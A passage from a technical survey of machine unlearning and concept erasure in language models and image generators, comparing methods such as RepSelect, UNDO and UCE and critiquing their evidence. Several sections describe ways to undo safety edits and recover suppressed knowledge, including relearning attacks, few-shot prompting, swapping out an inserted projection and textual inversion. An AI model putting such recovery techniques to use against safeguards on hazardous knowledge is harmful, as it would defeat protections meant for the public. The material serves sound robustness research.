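In the main test, RepSelect lowered the answer probability by 13 percentage points and NPO lowered it by two. Training on ordinary biology text or Wikipedia text had almost no effect on RepSelect's edit, whereas training on Wikipedia text reversed RMU in the experiments by McKinney and colleagues. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works gained nothing by training only in the minor directions, which raised the answer probability to 2.7%, less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

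When it had to write its own answers after relearning, the edited Llama still produced only 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 25.2% for NPO, the best older method, and 28.3% for the model without unlearning.

Sondej and colleagues also tried putting five solved WMDP questions in the prompt, none of them from the test. They tuned every method separately for this experiment. The five examples raised the NPO-edited model's score from 0.139 to 0.511, almost the same as the original model's 0.517. The RepSelect-edited model's score rose only from 0.000 to 0.001.

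### A tight limit on side effects

Each method had to stop once the model's predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.01. This limit is probably much stricter than RMU normally meets, since RMU changed predictions on ordinary instructions by 0.053 in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. Under this limit, RMU lowered the biology answer probability on Llama only from 16.0% to 15.9%, before any relearning. The biology comparison shows that RepSelect makes the model forget much more for the same side effects. But it provides little evidence about how quickly knowledge suppressed by RMU returns, because RMU had suppressed almost nothing.

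RepSelect's advantage does not depend on one choice of limit. Sondej and colleagues varied the limit from 0.003 to 0.3 on Llama. After relearning, RepSelect's answer probability was 7.7% at the strictest limit and 0.5% at the loosest, while every older method stayed above 11% at every limit. RepSelect's MMLU score was at least 68.7% for limits up to 0.03, compared with 71.3% for the original model, but fell to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. The older methods used the settings that had worked best at 0.01, so retuning might have improved their results at the looser limits.

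The results for tendencies are a better test of durability because, before relearning, some older methods suppressed the tendency as much as RepSelect did. On Llama, relearning completely reversed the older methods' edits for animal abuse. RepSelect's edit lasted, but the remaining effect was small, a 13% relative reduction in the probability per token. In one set of runs, the edited Llama gave each token of an abusive response a probability of 12.8% before relearning and 17.8% afterwards. The second figure is higher than the original Llama's 15.6% before any relearning, but lower than the original's probability after the same training.

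Sondej and colleagues point out that reductions in token probability compound. If each token becomes 13% less likely, a 50-token response keeps 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. But this figure applies to one exact response, and a huge number of others could also give a user harmful advice. Compounding matters more for a fact that can be worded in only a few ways, though answers that state such facts are also much shorter.

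Without a retain-only model, it is unclear how close any of these scores comes to removal. Some versions of RepSelect seem to go too far. With settings chosen for the test with examples in the prompt, the average token probability in the abusive responses fell almost to zero. A model that had never learned to give such advice should still predict many of the words, because the responses are in ordinary English.

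Two features of the biology test also limit how far the result generalises. The forget set consisted of 567 short sentences that paraphrased the facts in the test questions, so the experiment does not show that RepSelect removes related facts outside that set. The relearning was brief, with ten passes over 282 such sentences, probably fewer than 300,000 tokens in total, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million.

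### Whether the minor components are specific to the target

The variance measurements by Sondej and colleagues do not support their claim that RepSelect works because minor components are more specific to the forget set. The table shows each component group's share of the variance on Llama for the WMDP biology texts and for retained biology texts.

| Components | Share of forget-set variance | Share of retain-set variance | Ratio |
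|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The ratio is highest for the dominant components, so by this measure they are the most characteristic of the forget set. The paper states that the top 50 components hold 36.4% of the retain-set variance, but according to the table the top 100 hold only 14.4%.

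The texts that activate each component also provide mixed evidence. One minor component in Qwen3-8B responded strongly to the elementary fact that *Bordetella pertussis* is a bacterium, while a dominant one responded to a technical sentence about how a rotavirus attaches to cells.

The variance is still a reason to edit mainly along the minor components, even if they are not specific to the target. Each of the top ten components holds about 0.45% of the retain-set variance, about 13 times as much as each of the last hundred. Changing the weights along a dominant component therefore disturbs the model's behaviour on retained text much more than an equal change along a minor one.

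K-FADE also favours the changes that disturb retained text least, and Sondej and colleagues justify a newer version of RepSelect on the same principle. The new version takes the dominant directions from the retain set and divides by the square of each singular value, which approximates dividing by the variance on retained text. In preliminary tests without the temporary addition to the weights, it was the best or nearly the best version for every combination of model and target. They now recommend it, although their main results come from the older version.

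Training on 1,600 passages from biology papers reversed K-FADE, while ten passes over 282 biology web pages barely affected RepSelect, which is puzzling if the two methods share a principle. The tests may explain the difference. McKinney and colleagues counted correct multiple-choice answers, while Sondej and colleagues mainly measured the probability of the answer's text. These two kinds of test can disagree, as they did for PISCES. RepSelect also trained on statements of the tested facts, and it was not compared directly with K-FADE.

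Another experiment by Sondej and colleagues more directly supports avoiding the dominant components. They restricted the edit to one range of components at a time. Edits to the less dominant ranges generally suppressed the target more and lost less of their effect during relearning. For animal abuse on Qwen, however, edits to the more dominant ranges suppressed the target more at first, but their effect did not last as well.

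### A separate test of minor components

Xiao and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the gradient. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the leading components from an activation before computing the unlearning loss. With RMU, for example, the loss penalises only the distance between the rest of the activation and the random target.

Xiao and colleagues also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from the gradient. The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B for MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP layers' outputs to be at right angles to the original ones. After the edit, Xiao's team retrained each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, following Deeb and Roger. Each cell gives multiple-choice accuracy before and after this retraining.

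| Edit | WMDP security | WMDP biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| With MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The original model scored 57.6% on security, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on dates. MCU did little by itself, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the scores after relearning by a further 3 to 9 points. With both, MMLU scores were 63.8% to 64.7%, close to the original 65.1%.

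These results support the idea that edits last longer when they avoid dominant components, and they come from multiple-choice questions, which the main RepSelect experiments do not use. However, they are only partly independent of RepSelect, because the strongest results depend on a method by two of its three authors.

To test whether the choice of components mattered, Xiao and colleagues used the same method to remove the same number of middle components or random directions. Accuracy on security after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the leading components, 36.9% with middle components and 37.6% with random directions. The corresponding biology scores were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. The pattern fits the theory, but the biology differences are small compared with the effects of other settings. Removing two directions instead of eight raised the biology score after relearning to 36.7%,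 which is worse than CIR without MCU.

The final biology scores are well below the scores of about 40% that models trained on filtered data achieved. These edits may therefore overshoot, as RMU and ELM seem to, although the models and the selection of questions differ.

### A projection inside the network

Knowledge can also return when a later edit partly undoes an earlier one, as Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 7B unlearn school biology, which lowered its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. When they then made it unlearn chemistry, biology accuracy rose to 41.1%, and after physics to 44.7%. In most layers, the gradients for unlearning biology and chemistry pointed in partly opposite directions.

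Their remedy is to insert a projection after some of the MLP layers:

*P* = *I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*

The rows of *Q* are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and *P* removes the part of an activation that lies along them. This extends directional ablation to several directions at once. To choose the directions, Wu and colleagues take the activations on the forgotten subject, remove everything they share with activations on retained subjects, and compute the principal components of what is left. They adjust *Q* by further training and add two directions for each new subject.

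After the model forgot four subjects in sequence, the method scored 0.905 on a measure that combines forgetting with performance on retained subjects. The next best method scored 0.785. In a relearning test, Wu and colleagues made the model forget one biology topic, "genes and traits", then trained it for five passes on classification and heredity. They report that accuracy on the forgotten topic was then 38.3%, compared with 50.6% for the best of the other methods.

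Wu and colleagues attribute this to the projection being irreversible. If *P* deletes the first component, the activations (2, 1) and (5, 1) both become (0, 1), and it is impossible to work out from (0, 1) alone which one it was. But the projection is irreversible only for activations that pass through it. The method trains only about 100,000 numbers in a model with seven billion weights, so nearly all the original weights stay the same. Anyone who has the weights can replace *P* with the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. The relearning result is therefore more relevant when a company controls the model and lets customers fine-tune it than when the weights are open.

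### Why copying a retain-only model's outputs is not enough

If the problem is that old weights still hold the knowledge, an editor could move the desired behaviour into new ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began by testing whether perfect output would be enough without new weights. (This is a different team from the one that developed the Unlearning Depth Score.)

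In the first experiment, a small language model with 100 million weights trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, then had to forget Korean. A retain-only model trained on English alone. In the second experiment, a model with 300 million weights learned all four operations of arithmetic, then had to forget multiplication and division. The retain-only model learned only addition and subtraction.

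Lee and colleagues then trained the full model to imitate the retain-only model's predictions on both the retained and the forgotten material, until their outputs were almost the same. But when they trained both models on the forgotten material, the imitating model relearned it much faster than the retain-only model learned it. A network with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same retain-only model, learned the material at nearly the same speed as the retain-only model.

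The imitator and the random network had learned from the same teacher, so the difference must come from their starting weights. This is unusually clear evidence that a model can pass every test of its ordinary output and still hold knowledge in its weights. It also shows that a better training target for the output alone would not solve the problem.

### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. If no model trained only on the retained data is available, the teacher can be a model edited by an ordinary method. The student starts with random weights and learns only from the teacher's predictions, so knowledge that remains in the teacher but does not affect its predictions should not reach the student.

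This depends on how well the edit hides the knowledge, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, not only from its top choice. If a teacher trained to refuse still ranks the right answer above the wrong ones, an accurate student will learn that ranking. MaxEnt, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues used, avoids this problem by training the teacher to give all tokens equal probability on the material to be forgotten.

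In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher edited with MaxEnt answered 80% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. The teacher edited with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student. Distillation still made every edit more resistant to relearning, and in some cases the student relearned almost as slowly as the retain-only model. The test was demanding because Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and judged each model by the fastest relearning at each stage.

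Training a student from random weights costs a great deal of compute, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs):

1. Edit the model with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the edited model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on retained tasks, or has seen the pretraining data once.

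The second step replaces the weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.26. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old weights remains and the copy is a fresh network.

A larger α made the result more resistant but required more training to repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while multiplication and division needed about 0.55 or more. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the distillation uses unlabelled text.

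The saving is modest for a large model. If the same proportion applied to Llama 2 7B, distillation would take at least 110,000 GPU hours, compared with one hour for the original Harry Potter edit and 5 to 20 minutes for each RepSelect run. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often distil large models anyway, to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run. These developers could edit the large model first and gain the extra resistance with little additional compute.

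Korean and multiplication are also easier to separate from the rest of a model's abilities than most concepts. A teacher can stop predicting Korean without affecting its English, but its predictions about British films and children's fiction may reveal a good deal about Harry Potter. A student could learn this information from those predictions even if the teacher never answered a direct question about the books.

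The test on WMDP was more realistic but less successful. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B after editing the model with MaxEnt or RMU. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and computer security, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining.

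The damage to the weights was also mild. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. The scaling disrupts the network's computation but deletes no information, because multiplying every weight by 4/3 would restore the edited model exactly. Any lasting removal had to come from the distillation that followed. The result therefore does not show how well a fresh network would resist relearning hazardous biology.

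### Keeping the knowledge in separate weights

Another approach is to confine a concept to particular weights from the start. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) does this by masking gradients during training, which controls what each part of a network learns. For Harry Potter, a developer would reserve a group of weights and let passages from the books change only those weights. If a passage gave a gradient of (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and only the third weight was reserved, the mask would change the gradient to (0, 0, 0.4). Deleting the reserved weights after training should then remove what the model learned from those passages.

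Like filtering, this requires the developer to choose the concept and label texts about it before training. Any unlabelled passage about Harry Potter would change the other weights too, and deleting the reserved group would not undo those changes.

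## Evidence from image generators

Text-to-image models are a useful check on the results from language models. They have a different architecture, but researchers erase concepts from them for similar reasons, such as copyright and safety.

### How a prompt guides a picture

A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of steps, often 50. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture, and the software removes some of it. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which enter the network through its cross-attention layers. These layers compute a query for each region of the picture, and a key and a value for each token of the prompt. The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds to the region. In a technique called guidance, the network predicts the noise both with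 and without the prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference to make the picture follow the prompt closely.

### Training a model away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned guidance around. Let ε₀ be the original model's noise prediction without a prompt and ε₁ its prediction with the name of the concept. Their method, ESD (erased stable diffusion), trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for the name becomes

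ε₀ − η(ε₁ − ε₀)

where η sets the strength. If one entry of the prediction is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.8 with "church", then η = 1 gives a target of 0.2. ELM later applied a similar idea to text. ESD needs no pictures for training, because the original model supplies the predictions.

The result depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and has a wider effect. When the researchers used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed aspects of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

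"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model. On average, the share of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. The classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to erase. Accuracy on them fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the edited model sometimes drew a church without its crosses.

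Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent the edit, even with access to the weights. Later experiments contradict this.

### Rewriting cross-attention with a formula

Unified concept editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024) presented in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. It changes the matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. Let *W*₀ be such a matrix, *c* the embedding of a concept to erase, *g* the embedding of a harmless substitute and *p* the embedding of a concept to keep. UCE looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

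∑ ‖*Wc* − *W*₀*g*‖² + ∑ ‖*Wp* − *W*₀*p*‖²

The first sum makes the model treat "Van Gogh", for instance, as if the prompt said "art". The second keeps its response to other concepts the same. The solution is

*W* = (∑ *W*₀*gc*ᵀ + ∑ *W*₀*pp*ᵀ)(∑ *cc*ᵀ + ∑ *pp*ᵀ)⁻¹

The second bracket has no inverse if there are fewer concepts than dimensions. UCE therefore also penalises changes to *W*₀ in general, which adds λ*W*₀ to the first bracket and λ times the identity matrix to the second. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* shows that an older editing method, TIME, is the special case of UCE with this penalty and no list of concepts to keep.

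Like ROME, UCE treats a matrix as a memory that maps inputs to outputs. It is fast, but it minimises the total error, so it may not meet any of its targets exactly. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with *W*₀ = 10, *c* = 1, *g* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5. The edit should map *c* to 2 and leave *p* at 5. Without the penalty, the formula gives *W* = (2 + 2.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 3.6, which maps *c* to 3.6 and *p* to 1.8. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, which makes it easier to meet both targets, but concepts with overlapping embeddings can still conflict.

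### Protecting the other concepts

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, make the protection a strict condition. Their first projection constructs the substitute *g* by projecting the target's embedding onto the space spanned by a set of safe concepts. The second restricts the change to directions that the protected concepts do not use. Let *r* be the part of *c* at right angles to every protected embedding. For a single target, the change to the matrix is

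Δ = *W*₀(*g* − *c*)*r*ᵀ/(*r*·*r*)

Since *r*·*p* = 0, the change has no effect on a protected embedding. Since *r*·*c* = *r*·*r*, it moves the target exactly to *W*₀*g*.

The table shows averages over the same ten objects. The classifier recognised 85.9% of the pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion model and 90.6% of those from unedited FLUX, a newer model.

| Model | Edit | Erased object still recognised (%) | Loss on other objects (points) |
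|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| | UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| | Double projections | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| FLUX | UCE | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| | Double projections | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The paper's text gives UCE's loss on FLUX as 23.9%, but its table lists that figure as the accuracy on erased objects. Most of UCE's 7.8% on Stable Diffusion comes from golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 56% of pictures.

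The protection is imperfect because the edit protects the embedding of a word by itself, but in a prompt the text encoder adds information about the word's position and from neighbouring words. Overlap is also a problem, as it was for edits to activations. The closer the target's embedding is to a protected one, the more the edit can disturb concepts not on the protected list.

Both closed-form methods take a few seconds. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds.

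### Concepts that return after unrelated fine-tuning

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. They applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on random concepts from the same domain as the erased ones. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the percentage of pictures from version 1.4 that showed the erased concept before and after this fine-tuning. MACE combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning, and EraseDiff uses fine-tuning alone.

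| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the best evidence that knowledge had survived, since pictures of other people could hardly teach a model one particular face. Language models recover in a similar way after training on other facts or on Wikipedia. In a test with ten celebrities erased with MACE, only 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought some back.

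With four of the seven methods, including UCE, some models drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane".

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a simplified linear model. If the gradients from the new pictures partly overlap with the directions the edit cleared, fine-tuning writes something back along those directions. This agrees with the finding that facts in language models share directions. Their bound is weaker than their conclusion that any overlap makes some return inevitable. It depends on the smallest overlap between any direction in the space of the new gradients and the erased directions, so it guarantees nothing if even one direction in that space has no overlap.

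UCE held up much better than the other methods, but its result on unsafe content means little because it had barely suppressed that content initially. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's edits last because they map a name directly to a more general concept, such as "a celebrity".

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

An edit can redirect a name without affecting the model's ability to draw what the name refers to. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an edit could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still leads the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to draw it and draws something similar instead.

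They tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, using several ways to bring a concept back without changing the weights:

- Textual inversion searches for an artificial text embedding that makes the edited model generate the concept.
- In the completion test, the original model carries out the first 10 of 50 steps, and the edited model finishes the picture.
- In the noise test, the software adds extra noise after every step, so that the model explores more possible pictures. The researchers run this several times and keep the picture that best matches the concept.

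The table shows the percentage of pictures that a classifier assigned to the erased concept, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains the whole network to make pictures of the concept less likely. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completion | Noise | Unrelated concepts |
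|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret UCE and ESD as avoiding the concept and gradient ascent as closer to destroying it. As they strengthened each edit, gradient ascent tended to settle on one substitute for the concept, while ESD produced varied pictures. They add that the division is not absolute. STEREO, for example, resisted textual inversion but often finished a picture that the original model had started.

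UCE ranked first in the fine-tuning experiment and last in textual inversion. It cuts the link between a name and a picture, and fine-tuning on other celebrities does little to restore that link. Textual inversion bypasses the name with an artificial embedding, so it doesn't need that link. A relearning test can therefore miss knowledge that an edit has left in place, as may have happened when EMBER changed only a language model's token embeddings.

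However, textual inversion can supply information as well as recover it. People also use it to teach a model a new object from a few pictures, so the embedding may give an edited model information about churches that it had lost. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), which finds starting noise from which edited models reproduce given pictures, faces a similar objection. The completion test also gives the model part of the picture. The noise test is better evidence because the added noise contains no information about the concept, though keeping only the best picture raises the score.

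Gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated concepts was 23 points lower than UCE's, so its low scores may partly reflect general damage to the model, as with some edits to language models.

### Restoring features in an edited image generator

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, adapted the restoration test that Jang and colleagues used on image classifiers. They compared the original model's activations on matched prompts, such as one about a cat and an otherwise identical one about a dog. They used sparse autoencoders to select 30 features whose response to the concept had weakened after the edit. They then built a fixed direction from these features and added it to the edited model's activations at every step, with random features as a control.

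Sixty-seven combinations of concept and method had enough suitable pictures to test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 40 of them, restoring the features beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points. These included 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

These counts are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the layers and counted a case if either worked on the same test pictures. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, against none for random features. For a dog breed erased from FLUX with double projections, the result was 11 of 48, against 8 for random features, which is too small a difference to show recovery.

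As in the test on image classifiers, the restoration may itself have supplied the concept, because the added direction comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Shi and colleagues say it is still unresolved how much knowledge is retained.

### Judging pictures and building them from parts

It is easier to judge whether a picture contains an object than whether a language model knows a fact. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a church, and a classifier choosing among 1,000 categories will rarely be right by luck, unlike a language model answering multiple-choice questions. Automatic judges still make mistakes. Some of the pictures that Shi and colleagues' detector counted as cats showed fur without an animal. Results also depend on which labels are accepted as correct. In the ESD experiments, the classifier recognised only 15.6%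 of the unedited model's cassette players, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who also accepted the label "tape player", found 78%.

It is harder to say what a model should be able to draw without a visual concept. If prompting with the name "Iron Man" no longer works, a user could ask for a man in red and gold metal armour. A model that had never seen the character might draw something close, much as a language model can deduce a missing fact from related ones. Knowledge is therefore more likely to have survived if the model can still draw a particular face than if it can still draw an object that it could assemble from familiar parts.

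This may also be partly why filtering the training data worked less well for nudity than for expert biology. On 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which its developers trained on filtered data, still produced 417, while version 1.4 edited with ESD-u produced 134. The filter may have missed some pictures, or the model may have combined what it learned from harmless ones to produce nudity.

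Combining concepts in a prompt also creates side effects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes erasing "vehicle" from a model, then testing it with prompts such as "car" and "red car" and checking whether the erased concept's attributes appear on other objects. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) gives the example of a model edited to remove cars, which can produce a blue dog when prompted with "a blue car next to a dog".
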